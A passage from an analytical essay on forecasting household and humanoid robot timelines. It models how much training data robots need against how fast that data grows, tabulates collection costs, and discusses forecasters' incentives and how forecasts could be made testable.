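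Even forecasts for home robots predict different events. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, suggests that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. Such a robot could arrive years before one that can work for months without help.

### A simple model of the remaining disagreement

Forecasters can agree on the milestone and still reach very different dates. Suppose robots need N robot-years of data, companies have D, and the total grows by a factor of g each year. The wait is then

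years = log(N / D) / log(g).

A round figure for D is 10 robot-years, which lies between the roughly one robot-year that companies have each published for general-purpose robots and the larger totals for other kinds of data. The need, N, is far less certain. Levine thought his company needed 10 to 100 times as much data as it had, which would put N at 100 to 1,000 robot-years if D is 10. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, an analysis of Chinese data factories, cites a data-platform founder who has an interest in a high estimate because he sells data. He estimates that a robot model as general as GPT-3.5 would need 100 million hours, or about 11,000 robot-years.

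A blog post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, estimates that one robot would need 70,000 years to collect enough data. It assumes that the robot must match the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2 and records ten useful tokens a second, which would take over 6,000 years. It then multiplies by about ten because no robot collects useful data around the clock. The upper limit, 100,000 years, comes from Goldberg's data gap.

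| Robot-years needed | Years if data grow tenfold a year | Threefold | Twofold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 13.3 |

Counting from December 2026, companies would have enough data some time between late 2027 and early 2040. If robots need 10,000 robot-years of data, companies would have it in 2029 if the amount grows tenfold each year, and in 2036 if it doubles each year. A thousandfold uncertainty about how much data robots need spreads the estimated dates over ten years if data doubles annually, but over only three if it grows tenfold. Someone who expects faster growth can therefore give a narrower range of dates without knowing any better how much data robots need.

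The amount of training data has grown very fast recently, at least for video of people. In February NVIDIA introduced *EgoScale* (2026), which used over 20,000 hours of such video. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model, released in November, used over 400,000 hours, according to 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*. That is a twentyfold increase in less than nine months. The start-up Memories.ai says it recorded a million hours in its platform's first month and aims for ten million by March 2027, Shao reports.

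But each further tenfold increase in data takes ten times as much recording. The Chinese retailer JD plans to use up to 600,000 people to record ten million hours in two years, or about 17 hours each. At that rate, 100,000 robot-years would take more than 50 million people. Teleoperation is even harder to expand because every robot needs its own operator.

### The data gap in money

Collecting 100,000 robot-years of data would take 876 million robot-hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost about $17.5 billion, less than half of Figure's valuation.

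Whether $20 is realistic depends on the kind of data. 易 found that Chinese suppliers charge 100–300 yuan for an hour recorded without a robot and 500–1,000 yuan for an hour of teleoperation. Teleoperated data may cost more than that to produce. A reporter at AgiBot's data factory saw about 200 clips recorded in a day at one busy station, which at just under 11 seconds each is 36 minutes of data. But *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* calculates that the average robot there produced less than seven minutes a day. A robot loses value whether or not it is recording, so idle time makes each hour of data much more expensive.

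The table applies these figures to 876 million hours, at seven yuan to the dollar.

| Kind of data | Yuan per hour | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recorded without a robot, market price | 100–300 | $13–38 billion |
| Teleoperation, market price | 500–1,000 | $63–125 billion |
| Teleoperation, estimated cost at a busy station | 740–890 | $93–111 billion |
| Teleoperation, estimated cost for the average robot | 3,990–4,800 | $500–600 billion |

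The last row is uncertain because it relies on press reports from the factory's first nine months and assumes that a robot lasts three years. Still, a forecaster who thinks video of people can supply most of the data robots need has little reason to worry about money, while one who thinks robots must record the data themselves may expect companies to give up long before reaching 100,000 robot-years.

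Growth may also slow as the sums get larger. 易 cites a forecast by the broker Zheshang Securities that spending on robot training data will grow about ninefold from 2026 to 2027, then roughly double each year to reach 174 billion yuan, or about $25 billion, in 2030. Spending in 2030 alone would cover the $17.5 billion. The broker assumes that prices will keep falling, so the hours of data would grow faster than the spending. However, there are no authoritative figures even for today's market.

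### What the model leaves out

Some recorded hours are useless, but losing them has little effect on the estimated dates. A data platform accepted only twenty-odd minutes of the half hour that 易 spent recording household chores. Losing a third of all their recordings would delay companies by only two months if their data grew tenfold a year, and by seven months if it doubled each year.

A lack of variety in the recorded data could add years to the wait. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* reports that workers at a training site in Shandong repeat one sequence of actions more than a thousand times. If recorded hours grow tenfold a year but varied experience grows only threefold, the wait is two to eight years instead of one to four.

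Better algorithms reduce the amount of data a robot needs. If that amount halved every year while the available data doubled, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and the twofold column's range of 3 to 13 years would become 1.7 to 6.6 years.

Substitutes for robot data could shorten the wait even more. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* considers 1,000 robots collecting data at once, with each robot-year supplemented by ten years of simulation and ten of human video. Dividing 70,000 robot-years by 1,000 for the robots, by 10 for simulation and by 10 for video leaves 0.7 years. But the post notes that simulation and video may not combine this way, for example if the hard part is learning how a gripper and an object interact. If only one of them helps, the wait is 7 years, and if neither does, it is 70.

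Having enough data to attempt a task doesn't make a robot reliable. NVIDIA's model got an average of 70% of the way through each of 72 tasks when trained on all its video of people, compared with 50% when trained on none. In Xiaomi's test, halving the failures took about ten times as much data. If that held, cutting failures from 20% to 2% would take another 3.3 years if data grew tenfold a year, and 11 years if it doubled each year. Practice on the job could make this much faster, as it did for AgiBot's robots.

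Slow adoption pushes back only the milestones that depend on large numbers of robots. It hardly affects when the first robot runs a home unaided, but it could add decades to the time before robots do most manual work.

### When requirements add up

A household robot has to see well, plan, handle objects, stay safe around children and keep working for months, so its date depends on whichever of these abilities takes longest to achieve. If a forecaster gives each of the five an even chance of being achieved by 2032, and they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For an even chance of having all five, each would need to be about 87% likely, which might not happen until the 2040s.

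When Rivière and Denain graded robots' progress on housework in February, they found it uneven. In the laboratory, robots could fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom fairly reliably, but they still had significant limits in watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash. Cooking simple meals was at an early research stage. A forecaster impressed by laundry videos could therefore predict much too early a date for robots that can run a household unaided.

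A single robot must also meet all the requirements at once. Newman points out that some robot hands can bend in as many as 27 ways and some fingertips contain thousands of touch sensors, but no robot hand matches the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost any outcome look unlikely, since a writer can lower the estimate just by splitting one difficulty into two. The title of Newman's list has given the number of difficulties as both 14 and 15. If each had a 90% chance of being solved, independently of the others, the chance of solving them all would be 23% for 14 and 21% for 15.

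Many of these difficulties aren't independent. One better general model could improve a robot's vision, its planning and its understanding of what the owner wants. If a single breakthrough would meet all five requirements in the example, the chance of having them all by 2032 would be 50% instead of 3%. But a better language model won't solve some of the difficulties, such as making durable fingertip sensors.

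Companies can also avoid some requirements. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads boxes on its own after an employee brings it to the right place. Amazon's Vulcan picks items in an area without people, so it doesn't have to be safe beside them. Long hours can partly make up for low speed. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people, and a robot that is five times slower does four hours of human work in a 20-hour day. Wheels make balance easier and let a robot carry more weight, though Newman notes that a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

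A warehouse can be rearranged in these ways to suit a robot, but a robot that runs a home has to cope with the home as it is. Long lists of requirements are therefore a better reason to expect a long wait for robots that run homes unaided than for the next task robots are paid to do.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Founders need investors to believe that robots will be useful soon. Activant Capital, an investment firm, observes that Figure's $39 billion valuation exceeds Goldman's ten-year forecast for the entire humanoid market. It also exceeds the roughly $36 billion value of FANUC, which has installed more than a million industrial robots. A founder who told investors to expect household robots in 2045 could hardly justify such a valuation, and someone who expected to wait that long probably wouldn't have started the company.

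There is reason to discount founders' dates, but not to ignore them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of general AI forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, finds that company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate and have been too optimistic, but that they also know most about the next models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. AI researchers in general underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022 they thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

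Critics have interests too. Brooks has a long public record of scepticism to defend, and Goldberg's company sells the kind of engineering he recommends. He also says in *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs* that he wants to "reset expectations", which gives him a reason to stress how long the wait could be.

Fixed public tests would help with both kinds of bias, because nobody could redefine success afterwards. Rivière and Denain have written some suitable tasks. In one, a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a computer case, and the computer must then start. In another, it must assemble a piece of IKEA furniture that it didn't train on, taking at most four times as long as a person. Brooks's prediction about dexterity would be easier to check if he had named tasks like these.

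Critics could also say what they expect after their predictions end, which Brooks's *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* leaves open. Founders could announce what they expect within a year and let outsiders judge the results. Figure's goal for 2026 is fairly easy for outsiders to check. In the company's September test, chores lasted minutes and 44% of attempts failed, which was still far from days of useful work.

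State of AI concluded from its own failed forecast that a prediction should specify which question it answers: what robots can do, whether customers reorder, whether the robots pay for themselves, or whether investors will keep funding them.

### What forecasters have to guess

Outsiders rarely know how often robots fail at work today. If one forecaster assumes a 20% failure rate and another assumes 2%, the model's dates for them differ by 3 to 11 years, even if they agree about everything else. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), companies also haven't disclosed how many humanoids they have shipped to consumers.

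Some published figures also sound larger than they are. AgiBot's public dataset contains a million clips, but *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* points out that they total less than 3,000 hours. Companies could narrow the range of forecasts considerably by publishing intervention rates for the same task at the same site every few months, along with hours of usable data and robot idle time.

Forecasters also have few past cases to learn from, and their estimates can depend on which case they choose. ChatGPT came a little over four years after GPT-1, while Waymo reached its present scale about seventeen years after Google's first self-driving project. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening such waits, Brooks accused him of the "this time is different mistake". The suggestion is reasonable, since AI agents now do some of the research, but we can't tell from one or two fast cases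 how much time those agents will save. Forecasters could compare several precedents, and they could build a track record before the household robot arrives by making many predictions that can be checked within a year.

An interviewer's questions can also shape a forecast, as Patel's did when Levine settled on five years. A better method would be to send the forecaster a written definition of the household robot and ask by what years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it exists. The interviewer could later ask how likely it is to exist by 2030, 2035 and 2045. In the survey of AI researchers, these two ways of asking produced answers 17 years apart. If one person's two sets of answers differed that much, readers would know not to put much weight on either.
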